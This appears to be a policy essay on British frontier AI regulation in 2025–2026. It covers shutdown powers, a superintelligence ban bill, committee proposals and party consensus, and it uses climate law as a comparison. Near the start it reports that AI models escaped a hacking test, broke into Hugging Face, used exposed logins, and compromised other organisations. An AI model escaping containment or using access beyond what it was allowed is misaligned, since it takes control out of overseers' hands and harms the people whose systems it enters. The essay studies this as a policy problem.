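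American pressure could still explain the timing in Britain, since growth had been slow for years and ministers were still promising the law in January 2025. Lobbying and trouble with drafting could explain it too. The department's papers from February and March 2025 would help to distinguish between these explanations, because a warning from diplomats, a company's objections and a lawyer's list of unsolved problems would each leave a different record.

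## Did the incidents of 2026 reverse the retreat?

British ministers delayed the frontier law while few voters were paying attention to AI. In July 2026, the month Andy Burnham took office, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details on other services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and discovered that its models had compromised three organisations. It said this happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, and it did not think they had tried to escape. Mondaq (2026) summarises both disclosures.

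These cases gave MPs who worried about loss of control examples that the companies themselves had confirmed, where previously they could only describe what might happen. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and reports spread of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how these events increased the pressure on Burnham to legislate.

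Burnham had not come to office with AI in mind. In July, the Financial Times thought AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet (LBC, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). When peers pressed his government about AI in his first week, they asked about funding and strategy after he broke up the science ministry (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

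### The emergency shutdown power

Some MPs wanted ministers to have new powers over AI before the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system posing a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, including Labour's John McDonnell and Dawn Butler and the Conservatives George Freeman and Desmond Swayne, but the government did not support it.

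Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* sets out how the power would have worked. Data centres would install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. A minister would give the operator as much notice as possible, and the operator could challenge the order in the High Court. After an incident, the data centre would have to reduce the danger and start monitoring for further incidents before it could reopen.

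Members of the House of Lords later proposed similar "last resort" powers. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office rejected them, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere.

The Cabinet Office's reply is a good answer to anyone who hopes a British minister could stop a model running in California. But Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI and supported the amendment, had also argued for the power in a simpler case, in which someone uses a data centre in Britain to carry out cyberattacks. The reply doesn't cover that case, which would become more likely as companies built more data centres in the AI Growth Zones. Ministers might have done better to point out that hospitals and banks could depend on the same data centre.

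### Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", resources that someone could use to build such a system. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an earlier draft, gives its first purpose as "effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom.

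The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can get round, displace or disable the human authorities responsible for it. This definition, based on capability, should last longer than the EU's computing threshold, which is easier to check but may become outdated. However, a developer may not know whether a system meets Sobel's definition until the system exists. The rules on precursors are meant to solve this problem by letting the government step in earlier.

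The law Labour promised in 2024 would have regulated developers, while Sobel wants to ban anyone from building superintelligent AI. A ban in Britain would do little by itself, because the leading developers train their models elsewhere. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), Sobel intended it as a first step towards international rules.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians. Fifteen were former ministers, and one signatory, Robin Butler, had been head of the civil service. The letter had fewer signatures than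 ControlAI's 2025 statement, but its demand was much more radical.

The government said the bill was not the right approach, though Figueiredo reports that it was "exploring" narrower measures on risks to national security.

The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its general principles, was due on 13 November. It is unclear what happened that day, as no report of a debate or vote has surfaced. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would not get much further without the government's support.

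### Burnham at the United Nations

Burnham gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly in late September and made frontier AI the first subject on which Britain would act as an "honest broker". He wanted a single set of global standards to give governments access to the information they needed and make AI development safe. He also said governments had to heed insiders' warnings of a threat to humanity's existence.

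A few hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, described the two leaders as on a "collision course", although Burnham had been careful to avoid one. Before they met, Burnham said he wanted to reassure Trump about his approach and was looking for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and having no further guardrails.

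The same week, Burnham decided not to sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for keeping AI under human control and requiring developers to test frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but the United States and China did not.

Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* quotes the former Labour cabinet minister Darren Jones, who called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government wanted to stay close to Washington partly because AISI had special access to American models. His recent time in the cabinet gives his explanation some weight, but he was not describing a decision he had taken part in.

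Britain had called the Paris summit statement weak on security. The Nordic declaration concentrated on the dangers missing from that statement, but Britain still did not sign. American pressure is therefore a better explanation for this refusal than for the one in Paris. Burnham's stated reason was that the G20 plan would bring together "welcome initiatives" such as Norway's. A mediator may well want to avoid committing to mandatory tests before negotiations begin, but Canada and Germany are also in the G20 and signed, evidently not thinking that this would stop them negotiating there.

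Concern had also grown in the EU, as shown by support from Germany and Ireland and by European leaders' calls that autumn for slower frontier development. But lawmakers had settled the changes in EU law that took effect that summer before the attack on Hugging Face, so the changes were not a response to it.

### How ministers justified waiting

At Labour's conference that autumn, Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and to develop a global code. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, said there that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

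The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has a licence to use. A developer that copies other material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Developers can also train a model abroad and offer it in Britain. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

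His point about data centres was true at the time, but ministers were spending public money to end the shortage of computing capacity, through the AI Growth Zones and new supercomputers. It would be odd to rely on that shortage for safety.

Narayan made a better argument in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said that developers were openly distributing increasingly capable models, so no country could be "an isolated island". The government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not "look to law alone", and he named scientific expertise and institutions as other tools. He had been similarly open-ended on 23 September, when he wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

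National law can't stop someone downloading a model that a foreign company has published, which is a strong objection to relying on a British ban. The objection is weaker against duties on companies that do business in Britain, since the EU was already enforcing such duties and Australia promised its own in November without waiting for a treaty.

Ministers sometimes threatened to legislate. Hughes reports that officials had told AI companies that Britain expected full visibility of new models, and warned that it might legislate for transparency. This was weeks after Anthropic reportedly kept a model from AISI. The threat would have been more convincing if the government had published a draft bill.

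### Two committees asked for a law

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament, called for a new AI bill. Its subject was the threat AI poses to human rights, a much wider issue than frontier safety.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to Labour's original promise. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, had asked Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on 13 October about mandatory safety tests and incident reports. In mid-November, the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill.

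According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether its models met it. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns.

The committee proposed a regulator with the power to:

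  - require independent checks of a developer's safety claims;
  - pause high-risk training and testing;
  - delay or prohibit a model's deployment;
  - suspend a service if nobody can control its risks.

These powers would apply while a company was still developing a model. The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a law covering only products on sale might not have applied to them.

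The new regulator would be separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This separation might also preserve some of the trust that Matt Clifford had wanted to protect, because the people testing a company's model would have no power to punish the company. AISI's relationship with companies would still change, since they would know that its findings could lead to an order.

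The committee still supported growth. It calculated that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and hoped that Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems. It also argued for legal duties on the grounds that safeguards encourage adoption, an argument ministers had used to defend voluntary testing.

The committee said that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home, but it asked for the bill only in the next parliamentary session, which may not begin until late 2027. Ministers could have acted sooner, because they can introduce a bill in the middle of a session if they think it urgent.

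### AISI's letter and the four guardrails

In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not identified the attackers. He said that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence anyone had taken personal data.

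He was appearing before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Most of his warning came from a letter he had received the previous day from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far it would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

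They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had no power to act on this judgement, but it had persuaded the prime minister to repeat it in public.

Burnham then set out four principles, which his office called guardrails. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they are:

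  1. Control: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.

  2. Transparency: developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.

  3. Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage the risks, possibly while working inside the companies.

  4. AI for good: developers seek the greatest benefit and keep the technology from people who would misuse it.

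Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. They do in part, but the report was about powers and duties in British law, while the principles are a starting point for an international negotiation. The table compares the principles with the report's ten gaps, as SCL lists them.

| Gap in British safeguards | Do the four guardrails address it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | No |
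| No legal power to get access to models | Partly: experts could check models, but nothing is said about compulsion |
| No independent checks of developers' safety claims | Yes |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Partly, through control "at every level" |
| No mandatory safety assessment before deployment | Partly: checks, but not as a condition of release |
| No mandatory reports of incidents and near misses | Partly: rapid reports of incidents, with no stated penalty |
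| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment | Partly: people should be able to intervene, but no public body gets the power |
| Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release | Partly, by keeping models from bad actors |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No |

Short summit principles can't be expected to settle liability law, but several of the gaps are about who could force a company to act, and Burnham left that question open. When Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, mentioning that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed.

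### What had changed by the end of November?

Official language changed a great deal during 2026. In January, Keir Starmer's government was still presenting AI mainly as a route to growth. By November his successor, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI could escape human control and promising to put it at the top of the G20 agenda. He said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken the attack on the benefits department and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". That seems a little unfair given Burnham's UN speech, though most of his specific proposals did come after the attack.

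The Budget also added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing, so the total may overstate how far spending on frontier safety rose.

Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI and decided to chair it himself, which should make it easier to settle disputes between departments. Its two tasks were to "unlock the opportunities" of AI and to manage it safely, so safety gained a place alongside growth at the highest level of government.

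The law on frontier developers had not changed. In its announcement of 30 November, the government did not promise a frontier AI bill, and no minister is known to have promised one by then. The government did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. That bill brings data centres and managed IT providers under cybersecurity rules and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It may limit the damage from an attack like the one in November, but it does not require a developer to test a model or keep it under control.

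Burnham was relying more on the Manchester Compact, the agreement he hoped to reach at the G20 summit in November 2027. AISI would publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries and the companies. The plan could achieve what a British law can't, since the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it could easily fail or produce another vague text, as in New Delhi, because Trump had already rejected international controls. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

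On the day he spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of the company's latest model to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV. In Britain, developers still decided whether to slow down.

### A new consensus, or a party divide?

The Liberal Democrats took the clearest position of any party. Their leader, Sir Ed Davey, called in his September conference speech for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for a safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nine months earlier, his technology spokeswoman had barely mentioned superintelligence in a debate on AI safety. The party now openly disagreed with the government about how far to go on AI safety.

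The Conservative position is harder to establish. Freeman and Swayne supported the shutdown power, and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith signed the letter about Sobel's bill, but they do not speak for the leadership. Kemi Badenoch warned against overregulation on 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so her warning is a poor guide to what she thought by November. The Scottish National Party signatures on the letter do not establish that party's policy either. Only statements from Reform UK, the Greens and the right-wing party Restore Britain could show whether those parties wanted a frontier law.

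The visible disagreement was mostly between ministers and other parliamentarians, including many in Labour. Sobel, Byrne and Jones, all Labour politicians, each asked Burnham to go further than he had. Nobody in these exchanges treated concern about frontier AI as belonging to one party, and Burnham thanked Rishi Sunak for founding AISI.

That looks more like the start of a new consensus than a party divide, but so far the agreement is only that the danger is serious. Politicians who share that view disagree about whether the response should be a ban, a regulator, a treaty or voluntary standards, which would impose very different costs on companies. The parties would find it harder to stay united if ministers introduced a bill like the one Byrne's committee wanted, because each front bench would then have to say which of those costs it would accept.

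## Is retreat by consensus a greater danger to lasting safety policy than polarization?

If British ministers introduced a frontier AI bill, the parties might divide over it. That could damage safety policy, since a party that loses the vote may promise its supporters a repeal. It could also help, since voters would have a clear choice on the subject.

### The case against each

Someone who thinks consensus is the greater danger can reason in four steps:

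  1. The main parties accept a weaker policy, so none of them gains by drawing attention to it.

  2. Parliament spends little time on the subject, and journalists have no quarrel to report.

  3. Voters who would object may never hear of the change, and those who do hear of it have no large party to switch to.

  4. Ministers pay no price for neglect, so it can continue until something goes wrong.

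Someone who fears polarization more would describe a different sequence:

  1. A position on AI safety becomes a mark of party loyalty.

  2. The party that favours strong rules passes them when it wins, and its rival promises to repeal them.

  3. The rival takes office and keeps its promise, because a compromise would look like a betrayal.

  4. Companies learn that they can wait out a law they dislike, and skilled officials find other jobs, so the rules achieve less even while they are in force.

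Both arguments are incomplete. Polarization gives an issue the backing of a large party with its own reasons to draft laws, defend them and keep talking about them. Under a consensus, parties can change course without breaking a promise to their voters. Andy Burnham, for instance, had made no earlier promise that he had to explain away when he began to warn about loss of control.

The case against consensus also depends on at least one party offering stronger rules if the parties had fought. In Britain the Conservatives did not want Labour's frontier AI law, so more open disagreement in 2025 might have led Labour to defend the law, or led both parties to say openly that they could do without it. The case against polarization depends on repeal being easy, which varies with the kind of policy. A US president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but a British government needs an act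 of Parliament to repeal a law.

### A model of five terms

A simple model helps show what the disagreement depends on. It covers five terms of government, and policy strength ranges from 0 (no safety rules) to 1 (the strongest rules either party would pass).

In each term, one of two polarized parties wins power at random, with even odds. One party sets the strength of safety policy at 1 and the other sets it at 0, so the expected strength in any term is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

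Under a weak consensus, both parties keep the strength at 0.2 until a shock, such as a serious accident, persuades them to raise it to 0.8 for good. If *p* is the chance of a shock in any one term, the chance that at least one has happened by term *t* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. This gives:

expected strength in term *t* = 0.2 + 0.6 × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ]

| Term | Shock so far, if *p* is 10% | Expected strength | Shock so far, if *p* is 30% | Expected strength |
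|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.26 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.31 | 51% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.36 | 66% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.41 | 76% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.45 | 83% | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.36 | | 0.57 |

With a 10% chance of a shock per term, the weak consensus does worse than polarization, at 0.36 against 0.5. It does better with a 30% chance, at 0.57, and the two are equal at about 22%. So under these assumptions, someone who expects frequent and alarming incidents should be less worried about a weak consensus than someone who expects a long quiet period.

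The assumptions matter a great deal, though. Politicians may forget a shock, or take years to pass a law after it. A shock may also lead a party that had opposed safety rules to support them. But a party that returns to office after its rival repealed safety rules may need a whole term to rebuild them. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Version of the model | Consensus, *p* = 10% | Consensus, *p* = 30% | Polarized, *p* = 10% | Polarized, *p* = 30% |
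|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A shock's effect lasts only two terms | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy rises one term after the shock | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A shock also moves the hostile party from 0 to 0.4 for good | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Strong rules reach only 0.5 in their first term, and again after each repeal | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

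Any one of the first three changes puts polarization ahead even when shocks are common, while the last puts it slightly behind even when they are rare. The model therefore can't settle the question, but it shows what to look for in real cases: how long a shock's effect lasts, whether it reaches the hostile party, and how much each repeal destroys.

Averages can also mislead when the danger is a single disaster that only strong rules would prevent. Polarized parties leave the country without strong rules in half of all terms, while a weak consensus does so in 74% of terms when shocks are rare and 39% when they are common. The shock that leads to stronger rules might itself be the disaster.

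### British parties competed their way to a climate law

Climate policy is a good test because Britain has had both consensus and polarization over it. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a legal target for cutting emissions by 2050. It requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, 12 years in advance. It also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that advises on these budgets.

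The Climate Change Act came out of party rivalry. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) describes how two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted a bill, which backbenchers from the three main parties introduced in July 2005. The Labour government resisted it. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to improve his party's image, published his own draft in September 2006. In October he asked Tony Blair in the Commons, "Are we getting a bill: yes or no?" Labour announced one in November. A former aide to David Miliband, the environment secretary, remembered Miliband saying that Labour could not be the only major party against it.

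Carter and Jacobs, who studied Labour's climate policy between 2006 and 2010, call this a "competitive consensus". The parties shared an aim and competed to look more serious about it, which in their view helped both to start the change in policy and to prolong it. The model does not include this condition, which combines the pressure of party conflict with the security of agreement. British AI policy in 2025 lacked it, because the Conservatives attacked Labour's delay without asking for the law.

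On 28 October 2008, the Commons passed the climate bill by 463 votes to 3 at its third reading, the final vote on its general content, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008). Carbon Brief gives 465 to 5, apparently because it includes the MPs who counted the votes.

These totals overstated how much MPs agreed. That June the Labour MP Colin Challen (2008), in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]*, complained that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for the bill at its second reading, which it passed by 344 to 3. He was a political opponent, but other evidence supports him. A survey in July 2008 suggested that a third of Conservative MPs were not convinced that people were changing the climate. In January 2010, 141 people hoping to become MPs ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last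 of 19 priorities.

Matthew Lockwood, an energy policy researcher, cites both surveys in the University of Sussex's *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (2025). He thinks the consensus had protected the Act from serious challenge and made it look stronger than it was, while many people mistakenly believed that the Act had created the consensus.

### Did agreement reduce scrutiny?

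In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised Britain's 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero, meaning Britain would add no more greenhouse gases to the atmosphere than it removed. Cuff reported in *Net zero law passes Commons without any objections* that the Commons passed the change unopposed.

Two years later Parliament approved the sixth carbon budget, which requires a 78% cut in emissions by the mid-2030s. A small committee of MPs considered the order, according to Hansard (2021). In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the Commons had debated it for 17 minutes and passed it with "barely any consideration given to the hard choices" involved (Civil Service World, *Anger as Sunak pushes back net-zero milestones*). Sunak had a political motive, because he was announcing delays to climate measures. But Rosa Hodgkin of the Institute for Government, a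 think tank that had called for better debate, agreed with him on this point. She also thought his speech risked politicising climate change.

Given what the surveys had found among Conservatives, the short debate probably hid doubts about the cost of the policy, and nobody had to answer them in public. A *Select Committee letter* (2023) replies that MPs who agree rarely need to use the floor of the House, which would be a good answer if these MPs had really agreed.

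Scrutiny increased once the parties divided. *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* (Cooper, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ministers gave MPs a half-day debate on the seventh carbon budget before the vote. The minister acknowledged in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026) that the Commons environmental audit committee had questioned her the week before. Sunak and several committees had asked for more scrutiny on its merits, so party conflict may not fully explain the change. Still, the change supports the claim that agreement between parties lets governments make large decisions with little scrutiny.

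The longer debate did not weaken the policy. MPs approved the budget, a cut of about 87% on 1990 levels, by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Scottish National Party and Plaid Cymru MPs voted for it and none voted against. The 85 Conservative and six Reform MPs who voted all opposed it. The day before, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to regret the order's effect on energy prices and industry (UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)), but such a vote does not block an order.

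### How the climate consensus broke

The consensus was weakening well before any party promised repeal. Carter (2014) found that criticism from the political right was turning climate change into a partisan issue under Cameron's coalition government and reducing his commitment to it. In 2012 about 100 MPs wrote to Cameron demanding an end to the onshore wind programme. Lockwood also points to pressure from parties to the right of the Conservatives, first UKIP and later Reform UK.

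Kemi Badenoch announced on 2 October 2025 that a Conservative government would repeal the Climate Change Act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) promised an energy strategy that would put cheap energy first, and denied that the party was giving up on climate change. May called the plan a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded ‘catastrophic mistake’ by May*). Reform had already said it would drop net zero. Lockwood put the two parties' combined poll support at 48%.

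The Act was still in force a year later. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, was due to propose a repeal bill on 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). The Liberal Democrat MP Pippa Heylings wrote in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy* that the party abandoned the attempt the night before. She suggested the reason may have been procedural, because Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet and only backbenchers use that kind of motion. The serious test will come if the Conservatives or Reform win the next general election, which Bob Ward of the London School of Economics notes is due by August 2029.

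The British consensus on climate therefore lasted about 15 years, which contradicts the model's assumption that a stronger policy stays strong "for good". But in that time governments of both parties set successive carbon budgets, and a Conservative government strengthened the target. Even after the parties divided, the law still required ministers to put the seventh budget to Parliament by the end of June 2026.

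### American policy changed with the president

American climate policy has been much less stable. Barack Obama set limits on emissions from power stations in 2015, the Supreme Court suspended them before they took effect, and Donald Trump's first administration repealed them. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden, and began to leave again on Trump's first day back in office. Carbon Brief notes that the second Trump administration also abandoned the country's net-zero target.

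AI policy followed the same pattern over a shorter period. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to give the government their training plans, their measures to protect the models from theft, and their safety test results. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

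The Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but had not finalized it. In the model's terms, American policy on frontier AI went from fairly strong to almost nonexistent that day.

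The testing institute that Biden's administration founded stayed open, and the Trump administration later gave it a role in testing models before deployment. This is evidence that events can change the position of a party that prides itself on opposing safety rules. The Trump administration could present the tests as its own national security policy without admitting that Biden had been right. The change was only partial, because the administration still rejected international controls.

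States also passed their own laws, including California and New York, which Democrats control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

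The push for state laws like these began before Trump returned to office. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, but Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. Some Republicans also wanted states to be free to regulate AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not revoke them as he had revoked Biden's order.

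In American politics, the losing side can continue its policy through state governments. Britain has no close equivalent. If a British party made frontier AI rules through ministerial decisions alone and then lost an election, its rival could remove them nationwide.

### Before and after a law exists

Retreat by consensus is a greater danger than polarization before a safety policy exists, because doing nothing is enough to prevent one. Polarization endangers existing policy, which an opposing party can repeal. Labour's frontier law never reached a draft, so in 2025 no party needed to promise its repeal. At that stage, the lack of a champion among the larger parties did more harm than a partisan fight was likely to do. A fight would probably have left Britain without a frontier law at worst, and the consensus had already done that.

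Polarization would become a greater danger if Parliament passed such a law. If both parties accepted it, they could correct its mistakes, adjust its thresholds, and keep experienced staff at the regulator. But developers might delay costly changes until after the next election if one party campaigned against the law.

This also explains why the EU's position looks safer than Britain's or America's. Several political families voted for the frontier duties in the AI Act, and the same broad majority left them almost unchanged in 2026. A consensus behind strong rules is the best of these conditions while it lasts. But British climate policy shows that it can end within a generation, so supporters of a law should protect it in other ways while the consensus holds.

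### Why some policies last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the American political scientist Eric Patashnik compared reforms that lasted after the politicians who passed them moved on with others that fell apart. Congress simplified the tax system in 1986 with strong support from both parties, then added tax breaks back over the following years. The 1978 deregulation of airlines also had support from both parties, and it lasted. The government closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines reorganised their businesses around the new rules, so returning to the old system would have been expensive for many of them.

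Both reforms began with cross-party agreement, so agreement at the start cannot explain why only one lasted. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes institutions and leads people to make plans and investments that depend on it. Political scientists call the second effect policy feedback.

Lockwood applied this framework to the Climate Change Act in *The political sustainability of climate policy* (2013). He found that the Act had changed institutions a good deal but had won only limited support from business and investors, and concluded that it "remains at risk". In a shorter article, *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* (2013), he wrote that "politics always trumps law". His pessimism looked excessive for a decade, as he later acknowledged, but Badenoch's pledge made it look much more reasonable.

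Patashnik and Lockwood's work suggests four supports to look for.

| Support | Climate Change Act | Biden's AI order | AISI in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes; only Parliament can repeal it | No; the next president could revoke it | No |
| Independent body | Climate Change Committee, created by the Act | A testing institute inside a government agency | No; AISI is part of a government department, and ministers can reorganise it |
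| Funding | Subsidies for renewable energy, partly through electricity bills | None of its own; depended on agency budgets | £66 million a year, which ministers can change |
| Groups that would lose from its removal | Clean-energy firms and workers | Few | Researchers and some developers that value its tests |

Putting a policy in statute makes it slower to reverse and lets courts enforce a government's own promises. The High Court ruled in July 2022 and again in May 2024 that Conservative governments' plans for meeting a carbon budget were unlawful. Nobody could have won such a case over Labour's manifesto promise on frontier AI. But a parliamentary majority that wants to repeal a statute can still do so.

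Independent bodies help in a different way, by making neglect visible. The Climate Change Committee publishes a yearly assessment of progress, and ministers must respond to it, though they can reject its advice and have often done so on flying and diets. AISI's judgement of the danger reached the public in November 2026 because Burnham chose to discuss its letter. A law requiring AISI to publish such a judgement every year, and ministers to answer it in Parliament, would cost little and would provide some scrutiny even when the parties agreed.

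Expert bodies also need defenders outside government. Lockwood compares the committee to a central bank and quotes the economist Adam Posen, who argues that public support protects a bank's independence better than any legal guarantee.

Policies gain such defenders when they fund things people would miss. Biden's 2022 climate law offered large tax credits for clean energy, and no Republican in Congress voted for it. Much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 Republican members of the House asked their leader not to repeal all the credits. The following July, Republicans ended the credits for electric cars, wind and solar power early, but largely kept those for nuclear power and batteries. The groups that benefited therefore saved part of a polarized policy, which no one managed to do for Biden's AI order.

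British climate policy has produced beneficiaries too, though perhaps not enough. Beament's *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* reports an estimate by the Confederation of British Industry's consultancy that the net-zero economy supports 1.1 million workers. Lockwood finds that such jobs have less political effect than their number suggests. Many of these workers do existing jobs in a greener way and may not credit climate policy for them. Trade unions worry that new green jobs have worse conditions than the old ones. Households were also still paying for early subsidies through their electricity bills.

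Frontier AI rules face a harder version of this problem. *Designing policies that intentionally stick* points out that regulation in areas such as climate often creates opponents because it concentrates costs on the groups it targets. A frontier law would put most of its costs on a few rich companies with excellent access to ministers. Everyone would benefit if the law prevented a disaster, but nobody could tell when it had done so.

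Lawmakers could still design a frontier AI law that gives some groups a reason to defend it. Mandatory independent checks would support a profession of AI evaluators, much as company law supports auditors. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies would come to rely on incident reports from the developers whose models they use. Insurers might base their prices on safety test results. A developer that had already paid to comply with European and Californian rules would save little if Britain repealed its law, and might not want its rivals to avoid the expense.

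Such companies are uncertain allies. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a duty to report breaches, but a developer that welcomes such a duty may still oppose a power to delay its releases.
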